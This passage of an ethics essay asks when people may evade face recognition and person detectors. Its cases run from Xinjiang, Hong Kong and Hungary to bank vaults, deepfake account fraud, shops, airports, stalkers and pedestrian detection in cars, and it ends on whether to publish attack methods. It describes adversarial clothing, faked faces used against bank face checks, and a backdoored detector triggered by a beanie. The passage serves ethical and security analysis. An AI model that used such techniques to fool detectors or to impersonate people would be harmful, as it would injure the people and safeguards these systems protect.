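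The judgment restricts what states may do and doesn't discuss whether people may hide. But if the police had no right to identify Glukhin in this way, avoiding identification would not have deprived them of anything they were entitled to.

### Sorting people by ethnicity

In 2019, Paul Mozur reported in The New York Times that Chinese police were using face recognition to pick out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, by their appearance and to record their movements. In one month, a system run by police in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, checked 500,000 times whether residents were Uyghurs. Unlike a watchlist, which is limited to particular people whom the police have some reason to look for, this software targeted an entire ethnic group.

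In Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region, cameras are only one source of data for a police database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It also collects information from checkpoints, phones and visits to people's homes. According to Chinese government documents that journalists published in 2019 as the China Cables, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps, which they called education and training, and placed another 706 in criminal detention. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity.

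Nobody owes cooperation to a system that helps intern people for their religion or ethnicity. A Uyghur in 2017 could rightly have hidden, lied or broken the law to escape such a system.

Adversarial clothing would hardly have helped, though. A checkpoint officer compares a person's face with an identity card and can tell them to take off anything that confuses the camera. Human Rights Watch examined an app that officers used with the platform and found in 2019 that it treated people as suspicious if they avoided their neighbours or seldom used their front door. Where avoiding notice is grounds for an investigation, wearing clothes designed to evade cameras could get someone detained.

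### Hong Kong's mask ban

In October 2019, after four months of protests, Hong Kong's government used an emergency law from 1922 to ban face coverings at public gatherings, including lawful ones. The ban had exceptions for work, religion and health, and the maximum penalty was a year in prison and a fine of HK$25,000. The regulation counted paint as a face covering, so make-up computed to fool face detectors would have been illegal too.

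Protesters wore masks against tear gas as well as cameras. They had also sawn down some new "smart" lamp posts, fearing that these could recognise faces, which the government denied. Bloomberg reported that the police already had facial recognition software, but no outsider established whether they used it on the crowds. The fear was still reasonable, because people who cannot find out whether a camera recognises faces have to allow for the possibility.

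A court struck down the ban in November 2019 as disproportionate. The Court of Appeal restored it for unlawful and unauthorised gatherings in April 2020, and that December the Court of Final Appeal upheld it for lawful marches too. The judges reasoned that peaceful marches had often turned violent and that masks helped violent people avoid identification.

This is the hardest case because the judges' reasoning had some merit. Some protesters threw petrol bombs and beat people up. A temporary ban of this kind might have been fair in a city whose voters could replace the government.

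Hong Kong's residents could not choose their chief executive in a free election. In June 2020, Beijing imposed a national security law with penalties of up to life imprisonment for vaguely defined offences such as subversion and collusion with foreign forces. The law did not officially apply to earlier acts, but police could still use footage from 2019 to decide whom to watch. Peaceful marchers therefore had good reason to cover their faces, even at a lawful march and even against the ruling of a competent court. People who threw petrol bombs did not have this justification, because any decent police force would have wanted to identify them.

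### Hungary's ban on Pride

In March 2025, Hungary's parliament passed a law against Pride marches in less than a day and without public debate, according to the digital rights network EDRi. The law let the police ban assemblies that depicted or promoted homosexuality and made it a petty offence to attend one. It also let the police use face recognition for all petty offences. Participants risked a fine of up to €500, eucrim reports. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) told the United Nations that the authorities could collect these fines like taxes, without giving people an effective way to challenge them.

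The courts resisted at first. The police banned one march on 26 May 2025, and the Supreme Court overturned the ban on 31 May, according to ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026). The police then banned Budapest Pride, but people came anyway, and it became the country's biggest anti-government demonstration in years, as Biometric Update reports in *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged*. The police later announced that they would not punish the marchers, but the government then threatened people who planned to attend a similar event in Pécs.

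The documented effect of the cameras in Budapest was mostly to threaten people. Six Hungarian rights groups said the government had obviously extended face recognition to scare people away, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026). Such a threat can deter people even if the police never run the software.

In April 2026, the European Union's highest court ruled against the 2021 "child protection" law that the ban relied on, and voters ended Viktor Orbán's 16 years in power. The police accepted that year's march. On 13 October, parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the 2021 law's anti-LGBT provisions (Hürriyet Daily News, *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation*, 2026).

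Human Rights Watch's *Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LGBT Laws Welcome, but More to Do* (2026) had already warned in September that more changes were needed, and Bayer's *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* (2026) reports that rights advocates still saw decisive gaps after the vote. A different act had widened the power to use face recognition. In June, the six groups had asked the government to reverse that change too, and to consult the public about which offences are serious enough to justify the technology.

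Budapest also shows that evasion may not be the best response. A huge crowd willing to be seen did more political damage to the ban than the same people could have done by hiding at home, or probably by marching in face paint. But they risked a fine, in a country with an election ten months away, so it would be foolish to recommend the same tactic in Xinjiang.

### Breaking the law without being identified

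Hiding from cameras can be a crime where the law forbids masks, or help someone commit one where joining a march is an offence. Martin Luther King wrote from Birmingham jail in 1963 that people should break unjust laws "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to accept the penalty". John Rawls set much the same standard, which a masked marcher doesn't meet.

There are good reasons for the standard. Someone who accepts the penalty shows sincerity and respect for the law in general, and gives fellow citizens a chance to reconsider. But these reasons depend on an audience that is free to listen and able to change the law. King had a national press, federal courts that sometimes overruled Alabama, and a Congress that passed the Civil Rights Act the following year. Rawls offered his theory for a "nearly just" society and accepted that other kinds of resistance might be justified under a seriously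 unjust government.

Candice Delmas defends some of those other kinds as "uncivil disobedience" in *A Duty to Resist* (2018), including covert acts such as helping people escape slavery in the United States. People who hid fugitives could not announce it in advance without exposing them to capture. Hiding from a camera also requires secrecy, because a person cannot give the police their name and still avoid identification. Breaking the law can therefore be justified even when it lacks the openness that Rawls requires of civil disobedience.

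Masked demonstrators also hide only their identities. The crowd, its banners and its demands are all public. Democracies treat voting in much the same way, publishing the totals but hiding who voted for whom so that no employer or official can punish a voter. Nobody calls people cowards for using a polling booth, and Brin's charge that hiding is cowardly is weak when applied to someone who faces prison for marching peacefully.

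Anonymity has a political drawback. A government can claim that masked marchers are criminals or foreign agents, which is harder to claim about a pensioner who gives a television reporter her name. Her example may also encourage others. Protesters who can bear the risk may do more good by showing their faces, but nobody else has the right to demand it of them.

### Who may judge a state illegitimate

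If dissidents may ignore laws because they consider their government illegitimate, tax rebels and terrorists will claim the same right. Thomas Hobbes thought that a state would fall apart if each person judged good and evil for themselves. John Locke thought that the people should judge whether a ruler had betrayed their trust. That works better for a revolution than for one person deciding whether to hide from the cameras at an underground station, who cannot ask the rest of the population. An opinion poll may not help either, because people in an authoritarian state have reason to lie.

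Jason Brennan largely avoids the problem in *When All Else Fails* (2018) by arguing that people may defend themselves against officials under the same conditions as against anyone else. If a violent stalker broke into a city's camera system to find a woman, she could hide her face or deceive the software. On this view, she may do the same when police want to find her to commit a comparable wrong. She has to judge only what the cameras' operator will probably do to her, which is much easier than judging the whole state.

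The main difference between police and stalkers is that police may work within a system that corrects mistakes. If a court will release a woman tomorrow and compensate her, she has some reason to submit to arrest today, even an unjust one. She has much less reason if the judges always side with the police or nobody will tell her family where she is.

How sure someone needs to be that a state is authoritarian depends on what they plan to do. Someone who wrongly believes that Berlin is a tyranny and wears a patterned shirt past its cameras does very little harm. If they smash the cameras, their mistake harms other people, and if they attack an officer, it is unforgivable. This is a good reason to leave people fairly free to decide for themselves whether to hide, even though many of them will judge badly.

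Joseph Raz gives a more political test in *The Authority of Law* (1979). He argues that people have a right to take part in politics and may break laws that deny them this right. Where the law already protects political participation, there is no general right to break the law for political ends, though doing so may still be justified in a particular case. This test supplies much of what the argument from legibility lacked, because it distinguishes a Hungarian who hid their face at the banned march in 2025 to protect their right to demonstrate from someone robbing a Budapest bank that same afternoon.

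### Odd shirts, phones and informers

Adversarial clothing may be unwise even for someone with every right to hide, because a strange pattern can attract the attention of police officers. Unlike a scarf in a Moscow winter, a computed pattern has no innocent explanation, so an officer who finds one in a search may treat it as evidence. The clothing can also put the wearer's companions at risk. Designs that look ordinary are safer, and a bright pattern stands out less in a crowd where many people have dressed up. Where officers check everyone in person, it is safer to leave the garment at home.

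Failure is also more dangerous for the wearer in an authoritarian state than in a democracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman has a 50 per cent chance of later arrest if she marches with a bare face and a 30 per cent chance if she wears computed face paint. The paint helps her if she would march anyway, but if she marches only because she trusts it, it raises her risk from almost nothing to 30 per cent. Because so little is known about whether these designs work on police systems, anyone who promotes them should worry about the second case.

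She is entitled to take that risk for a cause she believes in, if she knows about it. A foreign charity that hands out such clothing has a heavier responsibility, because it risks other people's liberty on a design it has probably never tested against the local police's software. It should tell them so, and recommend an ordinary mask instead where that would work better.

Another objection is that the state has other ways of finding people. EDRi's *New report documents authoritarian use of technology across the globe*, which Privacy International wrote, describes how governments extract messages, photos and contacts from activists' phones, and how spyware can secretly turn on a phone's microphone and camera. A woman who hides her face but carries her usual phone may gain nothing. Friends may also post pictures of a march, and some of the marchers may be informers.

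Still, the other methods often take more work. In 1989, East Germany's secret police used about 90,000 full-time staff and roughly twice as many informers to watch some 16 million people. Face recognition lets a state identify a whole crowd without recruiting anyone in it. If many people evade the cameras, the police can still pursue any one of them, but they may not have enough officers to pursue them all. That matters less to someone the police already want than to the thousands of ordinary marchers whom they would pursue only if it were easy.

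### Democracies that misuse cameras

Elected governments sometimes do the same things. *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026) reports that India's government has used surveillance technology and AI to suppress waves of student protests. *The global net* (Anna, 2026), a newsletter about surveillance, cites a Tech Policy Press report that Indian police used face recognition to identify and arrest people before they reached a rally. India has no law dedicated to face recognition, according to *Explained* (Kava and Karunakaran), and the Delhi High Court is considering a petition about police surveillance at Jantar Mantar, a protest site in the capital.

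In *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026), Privacy International deliberately refers to authoritarian uses rather than authoritarian states. The case studies of face recognition come from Brazil, Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories, and the United Kingdom. The organisation also criticises governments that ban face coverings at protests to make recognition easier, a practice also found in democracies.

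A right to hide doesn't depend on sorting countries into free and unfree ones. Hungary's ruling party threatened marchers with face recognition, and a year later it lost an election. A student arrested on the way to a peaceful rally in India has much the same complaint as Glukhin, although she can vote. She probably has better prospects in court, which affects what she should do next but doesn't make the arrest any less wrong.

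Treating all operators alike would be just as misleading. Berlin's police work under a published law that opponents can challenge in court. Their system may have many flaws, but it is far less oppressive than Xinjiang's.

### Purpose, accountability and remedy

The operator's purpose should matter most. If police use a camera to punish peaceful speech or to pick out an ethnic group, better procedures cannot make the search acceptable. Searching for Pride marchers would still be persecution even if a judge carefully authorised every search. The complaint about procedural fetishism is therefore important, though safeguards do matter for searches with a proper purpose.

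Governments rarely admit to a bad purpose, so outsiders have to infer it from what the police do. In Glukhin's case, the European judges were willing to assume that Russia was trying to prevent crime. OVD-Info was less willing, pointing out that the police did not use face recognition on a large scale against jaywalkers or fare dodgers, who also commit minor offences. In a single package, Hungary's parliament made it an offence to attend a banned Pride march and extended face recognition to all petty offences, which is also fairly strong evidence of a bad purpose.

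Accountability means that people outside the police can find out how the police use the cameras and can make them stop. It requires records, independent supervision, and courts or voters with the power to intervene. The same cameras can later serve a new purpose, as protesters in Hong Kong had reason to fear, and without accountability the public may not learn of the change until the arrests begin. If the operator keeps no records, an innocent person also has no way to show that the software was wrong.

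A remedy has to arrive in time and match the harm. Hungary's Supreme Court overturned a ban in five days, which was soon enough to be useful, but the police then issued another. Glukhin waited almost four years for an award that Russia refuses to pay. A court can order the police to repay a fine, but nobody can give back years spent in a camp, so people who face internment have a much stronger reason to hide before seeking a legal remedy than people who face only a fine.

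If a state uses its cameras to persecute people, they may hide even where the law forbids it, as long as they don't shift the danger to somebody else. Impersonating a stranger would be far worse in Moscow than in London, because of what the police might do to the stranger. If the cameras serve a legitimate purpose but accountability or remedies are poor, people still have a good case for lawful evasion, such as wearing a patterned shirt or a scarf. To justify breaking a mask law, they would need to point to a serious harm that no court is likely to prevent or repair.

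The relevant purpose is that of the particular search, because even a persecuting government does ordinary police work. The cameras on the Moscow underground can also help catch pickpockets. A pickpocket who hides from them cannot use Glukhin's defence, because police in Berlin would be right to look for pickpockets too.

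## Bank vaults, doors and vehicles: detectors that protect people

A bank vault is a simpler case than the Moscow underground, because the camera at its door is there only to keep thieves out. Suppose a bank uses face verification to open its vault, and a thief gets in by making the software misidentify him as the deputy manager. The bank owns the vault and may decide who enters it. Its staff have agreed to the check and know when it happens. The thief wants the money, so he can't justify the deception by appealing to anonymity, protest or fear of persecution.

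### Why the thief wrongs two parties

The thief wrongs the bank by taking its money, but he would wrong it even if he changed his mind inside and took nothing. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed and leaves everything as he found it. You lose nothing and may never find out, but he still used your home without your permission. A right to keep people out would be of little use if it covered only intruders who do damage.

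He also wrongs Maria, because the vault's log now records that she opened it and detectives will investigate her first. Software linked Alvi Choudhury to a burglary by accident, but the thief causes this mistake on purpose and benefits because the police aren't looking for him while they question her.

Even if a recording clears Maria within five minutes, the thief has still used a permission that the bank gave to her and not to him, much as if he had forged her signature on a cheque. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* that the victim of an attack on a face check may remain unaware of it throughout. If Maria does find out, she can't replace her face. In *Preventing the abuse of biometric recognition technology*, CDE Almería repeats a warning from Europol, the EU's police agency, that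 people can update a stolen password but not their biometrics.

Banks hire security testers to try to break in. If Maria has also agreed to let a tester imitate her, the tester can do exactly what the thief did without wronging anybody.

A woman who crosses a public square in an adversarial shirt may well wrong nobody, because she is allowed to be there and her presence won't be logged under another person's name.

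Evading a detector can be wrong even when no one is impersonated. A burglar who gets past a vault's night alarm undetected, for example, wrongs the bank. Impersonation isn't always wrong, either. People who wear the masks Leo Selvaggio made of his own face do not wrong him.

The staff's agreement is also weaker than it looks, because someone who must accept a camera or lose their job has little choice. In February 2024, Britain's data protection regulator ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, to stop using face recognition and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 employees. The regulator found that the company had not offered them a clear alternative. A bank can fix this by offering another way in, such as a card and a colleague's confirmation. If it refuses, its staff have a grievance, but that doesn't excuse a thief.

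### Crimes against face checks

Recent criminal cases involve bank accounts and electronic signatures more than vaults. In 2025, a man used doctored photographs to open 47 accounts at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in other people's names. In June 2026, an Amsterdam court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison, six months of it suspended, according to Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026). Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026) reports that he must also pay the bank more than €13,000.

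The fraud also harmed people outside the bank. Some of those whose identities the man used had only asked about a flat to rent, according to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). Criminals then used the accounts for helpdesk fraud, in which a caller pretends to work for someone's bank and talks them into moving their money. The face check therefore protected people looking for a flat and people who might believe such a caller. They had less power than the man who defeated the check, so face recognition is not only something powerful organisations do to everyone else.

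In August 2026, Spanish police arrested a man who had allegedly made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people. According to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026), he wanted digital certificates, which people in Spain use to prove their identity online and to sign documents with legal force. Police caught him after his face-changing software briefly failed and showed his real face. He also allegedly used more than 320 phone lines, many of them in stolen names.

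Two Vietnamese cases are larger. OECD's *AI-Powered Biometric Spoofing Used to Steal Over 1,000 Bank Accounts in Vietnam* (2026) describes a group that got past banks' face checks and traded in the accounts. An AI system wrote that summary for the OECD's incident database, so the number of accounts should be treated with some caution. In the other case, a gambling ring laundered more than 1 trillion dong ($39.2 million) between September 2024 and April 2025, according to Viet Nam News' *Police dismantle large-scale gambling ring using AI for money laundering*. Police had frozen over 500 bank accounts. VOV's *First AI-driven gambling ring worth over VND1 trillion busted in Vietnam* reports that police charged 21 people, but it gives the trillion dong as the value of the bets rather than the amount laundered.

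The gambling ring hired people to open the accounts, then used generated videos of their faces to approve transfers without them. If those people knew about the videos and consented, the ring did not wrong them as the thief wrongs Maria, but it still deceived the banks and hid the proceeds of crime.

As far as the reports show, all of these criminals used faked faces or documents, and none used an adversarial pattern. This fits a survey of industry professionals by Cao and colleagues. The respondents worried more about crude attacks that almost anyone could carry out than about sophisticated ones invisible to the eye, and said that crude attacks had already threatened their products. The survey measures opinion, though it is informed opinion, and several of the researchers work for Ping An Technology, part of a large Chinese financial group.

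Nobody knows how common such crimes are. Only a handful of cases are known, but there could have been thousands. Police forces have no unified system for reporting attacks on biometric systems, so Europol's *Biometric vulnerabilities* (2025) recommends that they report them in a standard way, according to Biometric Update's *Europol publishes guidance on preventing presentation attacks*.

### Burglars and patterned shirts

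There seems to be no documented crime involving adversarial clothing, but researchers have warned of the risk. Thys and colleagues (2019), who designed the cardboard pattern, warned that intruders could use it to get past surveillance. Australia's national science agency, CSIRO (2020), said that a "digital invisibility cloak" could have criminal uses.

The gap in reporting may explain some of this, since police who find a loud sweatshirt in a burglar's flat may not realise it is relevant. Supply is also small. Fast Company Middle East reports that noRecognition makes 50 of each item. But the most likely reason is that criminals already have a simpler option. Goldstein told a Reddit user that anyone who covers their whole face with a mask can evade face recognition without a complicated attack on the software.

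Impersonation is so serious because it can harm third parties, and masks can do the same. In 2010, Conrad Zdzierak, who is white, robbed several banks in Ohio wearing a lifelike silicone mask of a Black man. Police arrested an innocent Black man, whose own mother thought photographs of the robber showed her son. Zdzierak needed no knowledge of computer vision, and shops still sell masks despite this kind of misuse.

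The comparison has a limit, though, because a mask hides only the face, and a person detector can still find the body. A good adversarial suit might help a burglar cross a yard without setting off an alert, which a balaclava would not. The danger is greatest where software has replaced guards, as Berlin's police hope it will at public buildings, because an intruder the software misses may not meet anyone.

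### Whether a bank should rely on a face

Defenders of adversarial clothing respond to the vault case by arguing that no bank should rely on face recognition alone. In their view, a vault that opens for a faked face was already badly protected, and patterns that defeat face recognition do little to weaken a vault that has other locks.

Banks have good reason to be cautious about AI detectors. Goldstein says that AI systems are much easier to attack than ordinary software, and that a defender has to fix every weakness because an attacker needs only one. Cao and colleagues say that most doors with automatic access control are unattended.

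In the nineteenth century, robbers kidnapped bankers and forced them to give up vault combinations. In the 1870s banks began to fit time locks, which nobody could open during the night, so robbers gained nothing by threatening the manager at home. Many banks also split a combination between two employees. A vault that opens for one employee's face alone creates the same danger again, because robbers can force that employee to come with them instead of imitating her face.

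A second safeguard helps less if the thieves who can defeat it can also defeat the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one thief in 10 can fool the face check and one in 20 can get a staff card. If these abilities are unrelated, one thief in 200 can do both. If every thief who can get a card can also fool the face check, one in 20 can do both, and requiring the card only halves the risk.

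In Vietnam, the face check was itself an extra safeguard. Central Banking's *Vietnam mandates biometric verification for many online transactions* reports that the central bank required a face or fingerprint check for online transfers above 10 million dong, about $393, to reduce fraud. The gambling ring got past that check within months of its introduction in July 2024. ABN AMRO asked applicants for an identity document as well as a selfie, and the man in Amsterdam supplied both. Europol's report says that strengthening one part of a biometric system may achieve nothing if the others stay weak.

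Extra checks also shut out honest people, such as an elderly customer who has lost the phone that receives her codes. A bank should accept that drawback for a vault or a large transfer. A gym that uses face recognition to open its turnstile probably doesn't need the extra checks, because a stranger who gets in can do little more than use the equipment.

The reply does not excuse the thief at all. Someone who leaves their front door unlocked is careless, and their insurer may refuse to pay, but a burglar who walks in is no less responsible. If the bank was negligent, it may owe compensation to Maria and its customers, but not to the thief.

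### Four questions to ask

The vault and the public square differ in several ways at once, which makes both of them easy. In harder cases, four questions help:

1. Consent: have the people whom the system checks agreed to it, and could they have refused without losing much? If the attack uses somebody's property or identity, has that person agreed?
2. Harm: who is worse off if the attack works?
3. Second safeguard: if the software makes a mistake, does anything else prevent the harm?
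4. Other means: could the person get what they are entitled to in a less harmful way?

Most arguments about street cameras start with consent. Rachele Didero, who founded the adversarial clothing brand Cap_able, tells The Week that "citizens don't have the possibility in the physical world to opt out." Didero sells the clothes, but her point is fair. It doesn't apply to a bank vault, though, because anyone can avoid the camera there by staying out of the vault.

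Preventing harm should count for more than consent when the two conflict. If a woman never agreed to a camera, that is a reason to let her hide from it, but not when hiding would injure someone else. A second safeguard makes an injury less likely, but it doesn't give anyone permission to risk one.

The questions deliberately leave out the technique. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* mostly warns about such attacks, and gives the example of a terrorist who needs only electrical tape to make a driverless car ignore a stop sign. But it accepts that people may use the same kind of attack to protect themselves from autocratic governments, as they use the anonymity network Tor.

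### A shop that watches for thieves and profiles customers

A shopkeeper has the same right as a bank to keep people out, and theft costs shops money. But some shop systems also estimate customers' age and sex or record where they linger, and all of these functions can use the same person detector's boxes. If they do, a customer who hides from the detector to avoid being profiled also hides from the security system.

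When an honest customer hides from both systems, the shop loses almost nothing, only some data she never offered and the chance to confirm that she didn't steal. Staff can still see her, and tags can still set off the gate at the exit. A sign at the door is weak evidence that she agreed to profiling, especially if every supermarket in town has one. It is reasonable for her to wear the shirt and for the shopkeeper to ask her to leave.

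A man the shop has banned for stealing is in a different position. If he hides his face to get back in, he ignores a decision the shopkeeper was entitled to make, even if he intends to pay this time.

A customer may be justified in hiding his face from a shop's cameras if the shop banned him by mistake. In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The commission said that the chain's software had produced thousands of false matches, more often in Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in white ones, and that staff had stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of one. A customer who expects to be treated like this has a good reason to wear a cap and a scarf, and buying medicine in them harms nobody. Complaining to the shop first would be less harmful, but it is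 a real alternative only if the shop takes complaints seriously.

The same clothing could be used to steal from a shop without checkouts, though in an ordinary shop it would only distort some statistics. A Reddit user asked Goldstein what would happen if someone wore the sweater into an Amazon Go store, where cameras tracked what customers picked up so that the store could charge them for it. Goldstein hadn't tried it. If the cameras had missed the wearer, they might also have missed what the wearer picked up, and leaving with it without telling the staff would have been theft.

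### An airport watchlist

Airports combine verification at passport gates with identification against a watchlist. Most travellers accept both more readily than they accept street cameras. Cao and colleagues cite figures showing that over 54 per cent of Americans accept face recognition for security at airports and banks, and over 72 per cent approve of it for passport control and entry to buildings. A majority can't consent for everyone else, but its approval suggests that most people see a reason for these checks.

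Evading a face check at an airport is hard to defend, because other passengers rely on the check and can't protect themselves if it fails. Impersonation is worse, because the person whose passport the traveller uses may have trouble at every border afterwards. A traveller who objects to the camera can often avoid the software without weakening the check by asking an officer to look at the passport instead, as American airport security has allowed.

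The strongest complaint comes from someone wrongly placed on a watchlist. eu-LISA, the agency that runs the European Union's border databases, notes that decisions based on biometric matches can lead to a police investigation or a refusal of entry. A better camera wouldn't help if the list is wrong. In 2004, an FBI agent mistakenly put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, on the US no-fly list by ticking the wrong boxes on a form. A court ruled in her favour in 2014.

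Someone in Ibrahim's position should not slip past the camera, because the airport's staff can't tell an innocent person on the list from a dangerous one who claims to be innocent. If travellers could decide for themselves that their listing was a mistake, the list would stop nobody. But ten years is far too long to wait. Ibrahim deserved a fast appeal, and the government was at fault for not providing one.

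A dissident trying to leave a country that wants to imprison them is an exception. The exit gate doesn't protect other passengers from the dissident, so evading it wrongs no one. Travelling under a friend's name might also be justified if the friend has agreed and is already safe abroad, but using the name of a stranger still in the country would not be.

### A stalker or robber on the street

Suppose a man follows his former girlfriend home in an adversarial shirt so that the cameras in her street won't flag him for loitering. He isn't impersonating anyone, and he hasn't consented to the cameras any more than she has. A rule that allowed people to hide from any camera they hadn't consented to would allow him to hide too.

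The stalker's actions are wrong because of the harm they cause. Hiding from the detector is part of the stalking, just as a robber's gloves are part of the robbery. It also adds to the harm by making help less likely to come while he is there. It protects him less from later prosecution than a hood would, since his face is still on the recording.

A ban on such shirts would also take them from a woman who might want one for protection because the man she fears works in the control room. A man who had worn one to avoid detection could go back to wearing a hood.

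Canada's Criminal Code shows how a law can distinguish between disguises by the wearer's intent. Under one section, anyone who is masked, has a coloured face or is "otherwise disguised" with intent to commit a serious crime faces up to ten years in prison. A protester or a shy person who wears the same disguise without that intent commits no offence under that section. A court would have to decide whether a shirt that leaves the face bare is a disguise, but a legislature could easily settle this by stating whether the offence covers disguises that fool software.

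Police can seldom prove intent until the man has acted, so such a law punishes him more than it protects her. People who defend a general freedom to hide should admit that someone in her position bears part of the risk it creates. That risk looks small now, because the shirts are rare and no known attacker has used one. It would grow if effective clothing became cheap and police came to depend on automatic alerts, and the case for restricting the clothing would then be stronger.

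### A pedestrian whom a car might miss

A wearer has no reason to hide from a car's pedestrian detector, which is there to keep the car from hitting her. In 2024 the US road safety agency issued a rule requiring automatic emergency braking in new cars, for pedestrians as well as other vehicles, and estimated that it would save at least 360 lives a year. Goldstein points out that neural networks are often the most accurate way to detect pedestrians by a wide margin, so replacing them with simpler software that is harder to fool could mean missing more people in ordinary clothes.

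Several years ago, a Reddit user asked whether a Tesla would run over somebody wearing the Maryland sweater. Goldstein replied that the team had not tested it. He guessed that the sweater wouldn't work on Tesla's system because it was too different from YOLOv2, but he said he really didn't know and advised against jumping in front of a Tesla.

Newer evidence is mostly indirect. The nearest test of clothing comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research body. In January 2025 it reported driving three car models at night towards a dummy in various clothes. Two of them generally failed to brake properly when the dummy wore reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing, while the third avoided it in nearly every run. The strips are meant to make people easier to see, and nobody had designed them to fool a computer. Clothing can therefore affect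 how well cars on sale today avoid pedestrians, and the effect varies a lot between makers.

Patterns designed to fool a detector may be less effective than laboratory results suggest. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), by Ningfei Wang and colleagues, tested academic attacks on the sign recognition in commercial cars. Some worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but overall success was much lower than expected, partly because many cars store a sign in memory after detecting it. Cars may not do the same for pedestrians, because pedestrians move.

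CSIRO's demonstration is more alarming but concerns a different attack. The detector stops detecting a person who puts on a red beanie because somebody had hidden a backdoor in it, a flaw that a chosen object triggers. CSIRO warns that a backdoor in a driverless car's software could make the car miss objects on the road. This might endanger someone who happened to be wearing a hat that triggers the backdoor, and whoever planted it would be to blame.

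The wearer of an adversarial shirt takes the main risk, and adults may take risks with their own lives. But the driver hasn't agreed to risk killing somebody, and a child holding the wearer's hand, whom the detector may also miss, hasn't agreed to be put in danger. There are usually other safeguards. A driver should be watching the road, and some cars also carry radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light and doesn't depend on the colours of a shirt. A driverless taxi has no driver to watch the road, so it needs these other sensors more.

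Since the evidence is so thin, wearing the shirt near traffic is more careless than wicked. Dressing a child in one is worse, because the child can't consent to the risk and gains nothing from it. Anyone who deliberately used a pattern to stop cars from detecting another person would be trying to injure or kill that person. An ordinary wearer can easily avoid the problem by putting a plain coat over the shirt before crossing the road.

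## Deciding whether to publish an attack method

Suppose a doctoral student computes a pattern that hides people from a detector that police forces, banks and shops use. She could publish the pattern with the program that made it, publish only a description, tell the company that sells the detector, wait, or keep quiet. Her decision has wider effects than one person's decision to wear an adversarial shirt, because it affects what protesters, burglars and the detector's operators can do in other cities, and she can't take it back.

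The standard procedure in computer security is for a researcher who finds a flaw to tell the company responsible, give it some weeks or months to repair the flaw, and then publish. Criminals may find the flaw anyway, and the company can't repair something it doesn't know about. This works well for a bank vault, because almost everyone is better off once the vault is secure. But with adversarial clothing, the same procedure would have a researcher warn the Moscow police that protesters can get past their cameras, and repairing that flaw would leave the protesters worse off.

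The student should first work out who could use the pattern, then who could repair the detector, how long the repair would take, and whether it would be a good thing. People who argue for disclosure usually assume that it would be.

### Why software is a special case

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out what determines whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. They wrote after a dispute about OpenAI's language model GPT-2. OpenAI at first released only part of the model, in 2019, because it feared that people would use the full version to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Both sides borrowed their arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Its critics replied that defenders need to study an attack, that secrecy doesn't work, and that criminals could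 easily build such a model themselves. Two master's students rebuilt GPT-2 to prove how easy it was.

Shevlane and Dafoe answer that these arguments rest on facts about software. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Flaws are also so plentiful that criminals may well have found the same one.

In other fields, a published flaw can be harder to fix. In 2003, a computer security researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to one door in a building could work out the master key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible for publishing the method. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, which owners all over the world would have had to do by hand.

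Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant share of cases. Their main reason is that AI often exploits social habits, which are hard to change. For example, criminals have used a computer-generated voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Person detectors are probably harder to fix than most software but easier to fix than social habits, because an operator can replace a detector, but the new one will have its own weaknesses.

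### Who could use the pattern

Publication changes little if readers would have got the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. An attacker might discover the method independently or get it from another attacker. According to Goldstein, any competent AI programmer can quickly find a weakness in a neural network. A gang with such a programmer therefore gains little from the student's paper, but most burglars don't employ one and could gain more.

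The student may also tell herself that a rival laboratory will publish the same method next month. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave this out of the decision, because everyone in the field could say it, and have her ask what decision she would like the whole field to make. That is a good rule for a conference committee and a useful check on excuses, but it is much less convincing if the rival's code is already online, because withholding her method would then protect nobody.

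Readers must also be able to apply what they learn, which depends on whether potential attackers pay attention to research, how much money and extra knowledge they would need, and whether knowledge meant for one side is useful to the other. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help it build better bunkers. An adversarial pattern is useful to both sides, because a burglar can print it and an operator can add it to a detector's training data.

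The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to apply it but not skilled enough to have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone", and who falls into it depends on what the researcher releases. A new idea is most useful to experts who were close to discovering it, while code is most useful to less skilled people, because experts could rebuild the program from the paper.

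With clothing, the finished pattern matters more than the code. Anyone who can order a printed T-shirt can use a sharp picture of the pattern without understanding neural networks. Goldstein told Reddit users that nothing stopped them from making clothes with the patterns in the Maryland paper. If the student withholds her code but prints the full pattern in her paper, anyone can still use the pattern, and experts could rebuild the code.

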